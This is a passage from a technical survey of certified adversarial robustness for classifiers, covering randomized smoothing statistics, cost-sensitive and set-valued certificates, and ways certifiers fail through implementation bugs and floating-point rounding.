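W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, and smaller values raise it towards the bound for x + 1 appearances. The chance of error is now exactly α, and Voráček proves that no valid bound is less conservative. The gain is largest for probabilities near 1. For a unanimous sample of 100,000 copies with σ = 0.5, W = 0.5 raises the radius from 1.906 to 1.919.

If the sample is unanimous and W is 0.001 or less, no p below 1 satisfies the equation, so the bound becomes 1 and the radius is unlimited. This is within the agreed chance of error, but a cautious user could cap the radius. The program has to draw W only once per certificate, because redrawing it until the radius is large enough would invalidate the guarantee.

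### Stopping when the answer is clear

Many evaluations test only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, which means testing whether p_A is above some threshold. A fixed sample of 100,000 is often larger than necessary for this. If the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the chance of a wrong answer with 1,000 copies is about two in a billion. But a program can't compute an ordinary bound after every batch and stop once the result is favorable, because each check adds another chance of error.

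A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every copy, and the chance that any of these intervals is wrong is at most α. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

The union-bound version computes a new interval only when the sample size has doubled. The k-th interval fails with probability at most α/(k(k + 1)), and these bounds sum to at most α however long sampling continues. In the experiments, Voráček recomputed the interval after every 10% increase in sample size and adjusted the bounds to match.

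In the other version, a hypothetical gambler bets on each result. For every candidate value p, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability of A. After A has appeared H times in t copies, the gambler estimates its probability as q = (H + 0.5)/(t + 1). The next copy multiplies the wealth by q/p if A appears and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) otherwise. If p is the true value, the expected wealth stays at 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The program therefore rules out every p for which the wealth has reached 1,000, which corresponds to α = 0.001.

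If the classifier returns A for every noisy copy, the wealth for p = 0.5 passes 1,000 at the 13th copy, which is enough to conclude that p_A is above one half. A sample of fixed size would need 10 unanimous copies for the same conclusion, so being able to stop at any time requires three more copies in this case.

Voráček compared both versions with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries samples of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and allows each attempt an error probability of α/4. The table shows the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at a given ℓ2 radius, with σ = 1.

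| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

With a retrained network, the betting sequence needed 17% to 47% fewer copies than the earlier method. When the user wants a precise probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, neither sequence needs fewer copies than a fixed 100,000. Both took about 200,000 copies on average to narrow the interval for p_A to a width of 0.01.

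Sequential sampling also works with separate bounds. The program runs one sequence for A and another for the highest rival count, even if the class with that count changes during sampling. The four-step argument still applies because a sequence for the true runner-up would hold at every step, and its upper limit would never exceed the one the program uses.

### Replacing the samples with an approximation

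Lin and colleagues timed several methods at σ = 0.5. The standard procedure took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image, while Voráček's betting sequence took 1.2 and 24.9 seconds. For networks trained with noise, the betting sequence's certified accuracies were within one percentage point of those of the standard procedure.

Lin and colleagues' own method took 0.7 and 10.8 seconds. It runs the network once, on the unaltered input, and uses the network's slope there to approximate how noise would spread the scores. It then replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that is easy to sample. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and uses them to compute a Clopper-Pearson bound.

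That bound covers the sampling error within the substitute distribution, but not the difference between the substitute and the real smoothed classifier. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the scores vary little, but the program does not subtract any allowance for the remaining error. Their results suggest that this error can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method certifies 85.4% of images as correctly classified at radius 0, while the standard procedure certifies 8.4%. Both figures require p_A to be above one half, and 100,000 real samples are enough to determine whether it is, unless p_A is very close to that threshold. If both figures refer to the same base network, as the comparison implies, the substitute is wrong for most of the images, and the method's output is an estimate of robustness rather than a certificate.

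Lin and colleagues similarly criticize Accelerated Smoothing, which trains a second network to predict the class counts. The method took only 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but they note that it has no formal guarantee.

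## Certifying only the confusions that cause harm

An untargeted guarantee covers all K − 1 wrong classes and a pairwise certificate covers one, but many applications need a guarantee that covers only some of them. For example, a skin clinic may tolerate an attacker making its classifier confuse a mole with a wart, but it would be much more serious if the attacker could make it classify a malignant tumour as either.

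### The cost matrix

A cost matrix C has one row and one column for each class. The entry C_jt states how much harm results when an attacker takes an input of class j, called the seed class, and makes the classifier return t. For the clinic it might look like this:

| True class | Returned: malignant | Returned: mole | Returned: wart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mole | 1 | 0 | 0 |
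| Wart | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful targets of class j are the classes with a positive entry in row j of C, Ω_j = {t : C_jt > 0}. A cost-sensitive certificate for an input of class y proves that y scores higher than every class in Ω_y throughout the ball. It consists of one pairwise certificate per harmful target, so any method that bounds one margin at a time can produce it by bounding only the margins against those targets. For a mole, the only harmful target is "malignant", while for a malignant tumour both other classes are harmful, so the guarantee is untargeted. Adding a class to Ω_y cannot increase the radius, so a certificate for a set of targets also holds for any subset.

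An individual certificate depends only on which entries in the matrix are zero. The sizes of the positive entries matter for training and for a summary figure, the robust cost, which adds up the costs of all the harmful targets that a method failed to rule out for each input, then averages these sums over the inputs. This overstates the danger because an attacker can cause only one mistake at a time. For example, a malignant image with no certificate against either "mole" or "wart" contributes 20, but the attacker can do harm of at most 10.

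The true class determines which row of the matrix applies, but the operator of a running system doesn't know the true class. As with the malware file earlier, the operator can instead certify around the altered input, and the matrix again leaves fewer classes to rule out. If the system labels a received image "mole", the operator only has to rule out "malignant" within ε of that image, because the only positive entry in the "mole" column is for malignant.

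### Bounding only the harmful margins

Zhang and Evans introduced this kind of certificate for neural networks. They took Wong and Kolter's lower bound m_t on each margin and required it to be non-negative only for the harmful targets. In the three-class network used earlier to illustrate bound propagation, Wong and Kolter's lines gave a lower bound of 0.075 on the margin over class 2 and −0.3 on the margin over class 3. These bounds cannot prove the untargeted guarantee, but they are enough for the certificate if class 2 is the only harmful target.

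The definition measures margins from the true class but does not require the network to predict that class. An image that the network assigns to a harmless wrong class can still count as certified if the true class outscores every harmful one.

For training, Zhang and Evans add a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

λ · log(1 + Σ C_yt exp(−m_t)), with the sum over t in Ω_y

The weight λ balances accuracy against robustness. Since C · exp(−m) equals exp(−(m − log C)), raising a target's cost from 1 to 10 has the same effect on the loss as lowering its margin by log 10, or about 2.3. Training then pushes the margin up to compensate. A cost of zero removes the target from the sum.

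The table compares networks trained this way with one trained for robustness against every confusion. Each figure is the share of relevant test images without a certificate, for ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Harmful confusions | Trained against all | Trained on the cost matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 to any digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
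| MNIST: any digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: even digits to any digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog to any class | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicles to animals | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The gain is largest when few confusions are harmful. The uncertified share fell by 90% when the only harmful confusion was a 4 classified as a 9, and by 28% when 45 of the 90 possible confusions were harmful.

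The cost-sensitive CIFAR-10 networks also made fewer mistakes on unaltered images, with error rates between 25% and 32%, compared with 31.8% for the comparison network. The cost matrix may not be the only reason. Training for the comparison network minimised only the worst-case loss, while training for the cost-sensitive networks also used the ordinary loss and a tuned λ, which would probably improve accuracy under any cost matrix.

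### Groupwise and pairwise radii

Xin and colleagues brought the idea to randomized smoothing, which scales to much larger networks. Their groupwise radius is the usual smoothing radius with the most probable harmful class in place of the runner-up:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(max p_t)), with the maximum over t in Ω_y

Their pairwise radius uses the probability of a single harmful target. They prove that, for a correctly classified input, the pairwise radius is at least as large as the groupwise radius, which is at least as large as the untargeted radius. This follows because a maximum over fewer classes cannot be higher.

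Take the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.01, where class 1 wins.

| Harmful targets | Groupwise radius |
|---|---|
| Class 5 | 0.550 |
| Classes 4 and 5 | 0.217 |
| Classes 3, 4 and 5 | 0.197 |
| Classes 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.179 |

Adding one moderately probable class to the list of harmful classes removes most of the gain. If the runner-up class is harmful, there is no gain, even if every other class is harmless.

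### An algorithm that exceeds its error allowance

For an input of class y, the certification program extends the standard sampling procedure:

1. Follow that procedure to pick the leading class A and compute a one-versus-rest radius, from a lower bound on p_A with error probability α.
2. From the same main sample, compute a groupwise radius from a lower bound on p_A with error probability α/2 and an upper bound for each harmful target with error probability α/(2|Ω_y|), where |Ω_y| is the number of harmful targets.
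3. Return A with the larger of the two radii, or abstain if neither is positive.

The one-versus-rest radius helps when a harmful class holds nearly all the remaining votes. On CIFAR-10 cat images, with a network trained with Gaussian noise, it was the larger of the two radii for 0.9% of images when one other class was a harmful target and for 22.1% when all nine were.

Xin and colleagues prove that the groupwise radius is too large with probability at most α. The same is true of the one-versus-rest radius, but the program returns the larger of the two, which is too large if either one is. Adding the two probabilities gives a limit of 2α, but the errors overlap, which lowers the limit to 3α/2. The lower bound in step 2 is smaller than the one in step 1, so whenever it is too high, the one in step 1 is too high as well. The result can therefore be wrong only if the lower bound in step 1 fails,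 with probability at most α, or one of the upper bounds fails, with probability at most α/2. When α = 0.001, the limit is 0.15% instead of the intended 0.1%.

Using the more cautious lower bound for both radii brings the total back to α. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest radius the program can certify only slightly, from 1.906 to 1.894. Someone who would rather not change the code can run it with 2α/3 in place of α. The other half of α does not need to be divided among the harmful targets, because the argument for the two-way split applies to any fixed set of rivals.

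The program can return a class that the smoothed classifier does not predict. Suppose two harmless classes have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.41 and the only harmful target has 0.01. The pilot sample may well pick the class with 0.40, and the program will then return it with a positive groupwise radius, even though the smoothed classifier returns the other class. The guarantee against the harmful target still holds, because some class stays more probable than the target, but it does not cover the returned label. A user who also relies on the label has to test it separately and reserve part of α for that test.

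### Training for a larger radius where it matters

Any smoothed classifier can receive these certificates. Xin and colleagues also propose a training method, Margin-CS, which adds two penalties to the ordinary loss on noisy images. One covers images from seed classes with no harmful targets and uses their groupwise radius. The other covers the sensitive seed classes and adds up the penalties for each harmful target's pairwise radius, weighted by cost. Both have the form

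u − r if the radius r is between 0 and u, and 0 otherwise

so each pushes up a radius until it reaches the threshold u. An image with a negative radius gets no push, and the ordinary loss has to correct its classification first. The best thresholds in their search were 4 for ordinary images and 16 for sensitive ones, which means that training continues to enlarge the radii of sensitive images after it has stopped working on the others. Vote counts change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so during training the method replaces them with the network's predicted probabilities, averaged over noisy copies.

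The weight on the penalties controls the trade-off between certifying sensitive images and overall accuracy. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 3 increased the certified share of sensitive images from 22% to 51% and lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 67%. At a weight of 6, the certified share was 81% and overall accuracy was 58%.

### Separating a narrower claim from a better network

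The next table shows the share of images from one seed class that are correctly classified and certified against the listed targets, for ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The baseline is a network trained on images with Gaussian noise, without using any information about costs.

| Seed class and harmful targets | Gaussian baseline | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|
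| CIFAR-10 cats: any other class | 22.3% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10 cats: bird, deer or dog | 33.6% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 cats: dog | 50.4% | 92.4% |
| Imagenette petrol pumps: any other class | 64.6% | 81.1% |
| Imagenette petrol pumps: church, chainsaw or garbage truck | 75.6% | 86.3% |
| Imagenette petrol pumps: church | 88.5% | 94.7% |

The baseline column shows the effect of narrowing the claim alone. The appendix confirms that the seed class is "cat" in all three CIFAR-10 rows. The baseline's training ignores the cost matrix, and its overall accuracy is 65.4% in each row, as one would expect of a single network. The network is no more robust in one row than another, but the certified share rises from 22.3% to 50.4% because, for 28.1% of the cats, the program can rule out "dog" but not every other class. The 50.4% is a weaker statement about the same predictions, though a reader who sees only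 that figure could easily take it for a stronger result than 22.3%.

Comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of training. Simply giving cats more weight in ordinary noise training achieves part of that effect. It certified 50.6% of cats against every class, close to the 54.8% of Margin-CS, but overall accuracy was 64.2% instead of 67.5%. For the single target "dog", reweighting certified 72.3% of cats, so the new loss contributed much more there.

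Some of the improvement comes from labelling more animals as cats. Compared with MACER, which trains for a large radius on all classes, the version of Margin-CS that protects cats against every class cut the error rate on unaltered cat images from 40.1% to 11.1%. But it also raised the share of dogs labelled "cat" from 13.6% to 44.3%, and the total error rate on dogs from 31.0% to 53.5%. These changes nearly cancel in overall accuracy, because each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so the cats add 2.9 percentage points and the dogs subtract about 2.3. Xin and colleagues consider the trade acceptable because the cost matrix assigns no cost to mistaking a dog for a cat. Their reasoning is consistent, but it means a developer should check the error rate of every class before deploying such a network.

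Their robust cost figures are harder to use because at least one doesn't match the definition. With one harmful pair of cost 1, the robust cost should by definition equal the uncertified share, which is 0.496 for the baseline in the "dog" row, but the published value is 0.18.

They also compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans's method on CIFAR-10 cat images, using an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.25. For a single harmful target, the two methods certified almost the same share, 93.5% and 92.4%, but Margin-CS had an overall accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the older method. However, the older method's guarantee is deterministic.

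HAM10k, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, is the most realistic test. Xin and colleagues reduced its seven classes to two, benign and malignant, and weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With two classes, each image has only one possible wrong label, so the certificate can't be narrowed to particular confusions, and the matrix only sets how much each class matters in training. Margin-CS certified 34.4% of sensitive images and the Gaussian baseline 11.8%, with overall accuracies of 83.2% and 82.9%. The certified shares appear to refer to malignant lesions, since they never exceed the share of malignant lesions that each classifier recognises, which was 41.3% for Margin-CS and 15.0% for the baseline. If so, Margin-CS still misses 59% of malignant lesions without any attack, and certification can't correct those errors.

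### Letting the answer vary within a set

Assigning costs to confusions is one way to excuse some of them. Another is to let the classifier output a small set of classes and guarantee that set. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that this suits images with more than one reasonable label, such as a satellite image of a road crossing a river.

Here, a classifier is top-k robust at x if the set of its k highest-scoring classes stays the same throughout the ball around x, though their order may change. Suppose the scores are 5.1, 4.6 and −2.0, and an attacker can reduce the margin between any two classes by at most 1. The second class may overtake the first, so the prediction has no certificate. But neither can fall behind the third, so the classifier is top-2 robust and the third class cannot be predicted anywhere in the ball.

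A classifier can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-2 robust. If the scores are 5, 2 and 1.9, for example, a small perturbation may swap the second and third classes without displacing the first. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires top-k robustness for at least one k up to K (here the largest set size allowed, not the number of classes). Their formula lets k differ from one perturbed input to the next, so every top-k set could change somewhere in the ball. Their explanation and proof use a single k for the whole ball, which is the better definition because it guarantees that at least one set stays fixed.

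To certify it, they extend the GloRo method, which uses a Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. For each k, the program takes each pair of one class inside the set and one outside it, and subtracts from the pair's margin the most an attacker could remove. If all the results are positive for some k, the set is safe. If no k works, the network abstains. This takes little more time than an ordinary prediction.

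Under affinity robustness, the developer lists groups of classes, called affinity sets, and a certified set must also fit inside one of them. For EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, one choice of affinity sets let every class share a set with "highway" and "river". The table gives results for an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.141, about 36/255. An image counts as certified and correct if the true label is in the largest set the program can certify for it.

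| Dataset and guarantee | Certified and correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, single class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT, affinity with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT, any set of up to 3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100, single class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, affinity within a superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, any set of up to 5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |

CIFAR-100 is divided into 20 superclasses, each containing five related classes. As with the cost matrix, most of the increase comes from certifying a weaker guarantee. Leino and Fredrikson report in the published version of their paper that about 80% of certified images still receive a guarantee for a single class. These images make up about 74% of all images on EuroSAT, where the conventional network certified 80%, and about 35% on CIFAR-100, where it certified 36%. The relaxed networks therefore lost a few single-class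 guarantees and added many for larger sets of classes.

The sets are often sensible even when nobody prescribes them. On CIFAR-100, 78% of certified images had a set that fell within one superclass, although training for sets of up to five classes did not use the superclasses.

Leino and Fredrikson also object to the top-k certificates of Jia and colleagues, which prove that the true class stays among the k most probable. Computing these certificates requires the true class, which an evaluator has for a labelled test set but a deployed system does not. Certificates for sets of classes avoid this problem because they depend only on the scores.

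Affinity robustness is stricter than necessary for keeping harmful classes out. Suppose the predicted class scores 5.1, a harmless related class 4.6 and a harmful class 3.9, and the attacker can again reduce any margin by at most 1. A set of one is ruled out because the related class may overtake the predicted class, and a set of two because the harmful class may overtake the related one. The network therefore abstains, even though the harmful class is 1.2 behind the predicted class and cannot overtake it. A cost-sensitive certificate would cover this input. Affinity robustness is the better choice if the user wants a stable list of possible answers, and the cost matrix is better if the aim is only to exclude certain outcomes.

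Affinity sets are a natural fit for aircraft collision avoidance. The networks choose between hard left, left, straight on, right and hard right, and a switch between neighbouring instructions is much less serious than one from left to right. With each neighbouring pair as an affinity set and ε = 0.01, Leino and Fredrikson certified 74.9% of test points with a correct answer, and certifying a whole batch took milliseconds. An earlier method took 7.6 hours on average for each point it certified and ran out of time on 16% of points. However, the two methods were used on different networks. Leino and Fredrikson trained theirs to be easy to certify, using random inputs labelled by an existing network.

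### One sensitive class

In spam filtering the cost matrix has a single positive entry. The sender wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and never the reverse. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, by Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, builds a classifier for such cases. It computes one number g(x) and returns the sensitive class, such as "spam" or "malware", when the number is positive. The function g is convex, so following its tangent down to zero gives a safe distance:

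g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*

For example, let g(x) = x² − 1 and x = 3. The value is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary at x = 1 is 2. At x = 0, where the answer is the other class, the tangent gives no certificate because a convex function can rise above it arbitrarily steeply. The method can therefore certify only predictions of the class where g is positive. To allow more complicated boundaries, designers can first pass the input through a simple fixed transformation and then divide the radius by the transformation's Lipschitz constant.

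A developer can enlarge every radius by adding a constant to g, which makes the classifier return "malware" more readily. With a large enough constant, the classifier flags every file and has an unlimited radius. A certified radius for one class therefore means little without the error rate on the other. Pfrommer and colleagues set the constant so that accuracy is equal on both classes before comparing methods.

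Smoothed classifiers allow the same adjustment. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) considers a filter that flags an input as unsafe when the share of its noisy copies that are flagged exceeds a threshold τ. If the noise is Gaussian and that share is p, a flagged input stays flagged under every change smaller than the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.42 for τ = 0.5 and 0.84 for τ = 0.2. The lower threshold doubles the radius, but it also makes the filter flag every harmless input that has more than a fifth of its noisy copies flagged.

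To handle many malware families, Pfrommer and colleagues put two classifiers in sequence. A convex classifier labels each file "clean" or "malware", and an ordinary network then assigns the malware to one of 24 families. Their combined accuracy was 96.5%. The certificate applies to the first decision, so an attacker may still change the family but cannot get the file labelled "clean". Because the 24 families are merged before the comparison, this certifies the targeted guarantee directly, without a pairwise certificate that a particular family stays ahead of "clean".

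Files in this test are 512-by-512 grids of bytes, and the ℓ1 radius converts to a number of bytes an attacker may overwrite. For four common families, the radii ranged from roughly 5,000 to 12,000 bytes out of 262,144. Computing a radius took 0.003 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues don't expect an immediate practical effect, because a malware author can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes without changing what the program does. The restriction to convex functions also reduces accuracy on harder images. Their classifier was 68.0% accurate at distinguishing cats from dogs, while a competing Lipschitz network was 76.1% accurate.

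### When the costs are wrong or the attacker changes plan

All these guarantees depend on someone deciding in advance which confusions are harmless. With 1,000 classes, a cost matrix has 999,000 entries off the diagonal. Zhang and Evans concede that their datasets have no obvious cost matrices, so they made up tasks, including one loosely based on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Xin and colleagues reply that real applications usually have only a few critical mistakes, which experts can name. That is plausible for classifying tumours or malware, but less so for a general image classifier, whose developer may not know what others will use it for.

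Errors in the positive entries shift the emphasis in training but cannot make a certificate false. A wrong zero is worse because it leaves a harmful confusion without any guarantee. A developer who is unsure whether a confusion is harmful should therefore mark it as harmful and accept a smaller radius.

Xin and colleagues interpret a zero in the matrix as a confusion that attackers have no significant incentive to cause, while Zhang and Evans define the entries by the harm to whoever deploys the classifier. Harm to the operator is the safer basis for a zero, because it changes more slowly than attackers' incentives and can be judged without guessing anyone's motives. Incentives can change quickly, and an attacker who learns the matrix knows which confusions are undefended.

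Changing which confusions count as harmful is much easier in certification than in training. If the program stores a lower bound for each of the K − 1 pairwise radii, the developer can read off the guarantee for any new list of harmful targets without further computation. For smoothing, this means dividing α among the K classes, which loosens the bounds only slightly even with 1,000 classes. But if mistaking a dog for a cat becomes harmful, the network trained on the old matrix, which labels 44.3% of unaltered dogs "cat", needs retraining, because no certificate can protect a dog image that the network already misclassifies.

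## Checking that a certificate is valid

A certificate is valid only if its theorem is correct, the program computes what the theorem requires, and the deployed classifier matches the one in the theorem. If any of these conditions fails, the program still prints a class and a radius, so the output alone doesn't show whether the certificate is valid.

### Estimates in place of bounds

A Lipschitz certificate needs an upper limit on how fast a margin can fall. The CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses an estimate instead. For the predicted class y and a rival t, it works as follows:

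1. Pick random points in a ball of radius R around the input and compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Divide the points into batches and keep the largest norm from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit, and take its upper end as the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the margin by this constant, and return the result or R, whichever is smaller.

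The untargeted score is the smallest result over all rivals. Step 4 would give a pairwise certificate if the constant were a true upper limit on the slope. But the largest sampled slope can't exceed the true maximum and may be below it, and the fitted distribution can correct for this only if the samples contain some sign of the steeper slopes.

In high dimensions, random samples may miss the steepest slopes entirely. For example, suppose an input has 3,072 numbers and its margin is 1 − 0.5s − 9.5 · max(0, s − 0.5), where s is the distance an attacker moves in one particular direction. The slope is 0.5 up to s = 0.5 and 10 beyond it, so the margin reaches zero at s = 0.575. Random points in a ball of radius 1 have values of s with a standard deviation of only 0.018, so the steep part begins about 28 standard deviations out and in practice no sample lands there. Every sampled slope is 0.5,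 and the score is 1, almost twice the true radius. An attack that follows the gradient easily finds a counterexample within distance 1.

Delattre and colleagues use a similar estimate to enlarge the smoothing radius. Ordinary smoothing relies on Φ⁻¹(p_k) changing at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. If the base classifier outputs gradual probabilities and has a known Lipschitz constant, their theorem gives a smaller maximum rate and therefore a larger radius. But for a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.25, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is about 3 × 10¹², which is far too large to help. They instead estimate the constant by using gradient ascent to search for the steepest slope near the input, which gives 25. They also compute the rate only at the input, although a certificate requires the highest rate anywhere in the ball. They acknowledge that such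 local estimates "cannot be directly used for certification", and offer the resulting curve as an explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest.

Their formula can give too large a radius even when the rates are exact. It divides each class's value of Φ⁻¹ by that class's rate, then takes half the difference between the results. Suppose the values are 1 for the top class and −1.2 for the runner-up, with rates of 0.5 and 1. The formula gives a radius of 1.6, but at a distance of 1.5 the top class's value may have fallen to 0.25 and the runner-up's may have risen to 0.3, which would change the prediction. Dividing the difference between the values by the sum of the rates gives a safe radius, 2.2/1.5 ≈ 1.47.

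### Mistakes in the certifying program

The implementation of a certification method can be unsound even when the method itself is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws in the published implementation of GloRo, the Lipschitz method of Leino and colleagues.

The most damaging flaw was in the power iteration that computes each layer's constant. At every step the program divided a vector by its length, after adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights were very small, the true length could be less than 10⁻⁹, and the program then underestimated the constant. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network was no more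 robust than before. The program nevertheless reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

The program also mishandled ties. When it looked for the strongest rival, it excluded every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the top class. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the program certified the input at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for all three image networks they tried. Finally, rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights into zero, so the program certified every input at any radius.

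Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The specification here is the untargeted guarantee, which the program establishes using one Lipschitz constant per pair of classes. The program calculates with exact fractions. It also uses Gram iteration, which approaches a layer's constant from above, instead of power iteration, which approaches it from below. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares its singular values. After n rounds, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then the 2ⁿ-th root of the result. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, this gives 2.236 before the first round, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two. Every value is an upper limit on the true constant, 2, so the program can stop after any round.

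On a digit classifier trained for certification, the verified program certified almost as many test images at radius 0.3 as the original program did (95.74% versus 95.76%). But calculating with exact fractions is slow, and computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

### Rounding errors in the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself calculates exactly, which deployed networks do not. Most store numbers in a floating-point format such as float32, which keeps about seven significant digits, and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In float32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses sums like this to show that the output depends on the number format and the order of addition, which are determined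 by the machine and its software, not by the network's weights.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to find counterexamples against MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, found the point in the ball with the lowest margin, and tried tiny random changes around it. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the network, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest way, a shortcut for convolutions on graphics processors, had counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases, compared with 8 for a more direct method on the same hardware.

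CROWN, the incomplete method, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds create a safety margin that keeps it from certifying near-ties. But that margin is accidental, and Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN also gave a false certificate.

Rounding can also inflate the radius itself. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked linear classifiers, for which the radius is a single division and exact in theory. They searched the floating-point numbers next to the point where the shortest path to the boundary leaves the certified ball. They found counterexamples for more than half of the inputs on random linear classifiers, and for up to 15% on a neural network. These rates count a change as inside the ball if its computed length is within the radius. When they required the true length to be within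 the radius, they still succeeded, but less often. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable fix, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations, and in some cases they could still attack a radius reduced by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

A Lipschitz certificate for a whole network usually has much more slack than a linear classifier's exact radius, and that slack might absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this on the verified Dafny certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For the three ordinary float32 networks, he found counterexamples only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii used in practice, a search among images with 8-bit pixels found no counterexamples.

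The result changes if an attacker supplies the network. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and a matching correction to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost completely, and biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's results hardly change. But in float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, and the rounding errors remain after the correction removes the large values. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those images. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

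A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead requires each margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz bound plus a separate bound on the rounding errors anywhere in the ball. The rounding bound is a worst case, which a developer can tighten before deployment by running the network in float64, a more precise format, and measuring the actual errors. The table shows the share of test images certified.

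| Network and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It does not reduce the number of images certified for networks that run in float64, but it certifies none for networks that run in float16, a format with about three significant digits. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. Murray notes that most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Their proofs therefore apply to an idealised network.

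### Rounding errors in smoothing

Smoothing works only because the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs overlap. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding can destroy this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a number a, the rounded sum can take only certain values, and these differ from one a to another. A base classifier can therefore recognize the noisy copies of a by testing whether

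(x − a) + a = x

holds in the computer's arithmetic. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, essentially all noisy copies of a pass this test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier thus returns different classes at two points 0.82 apart. The standard calculation with 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, and even a more cautious statistical bound gives 1.26.

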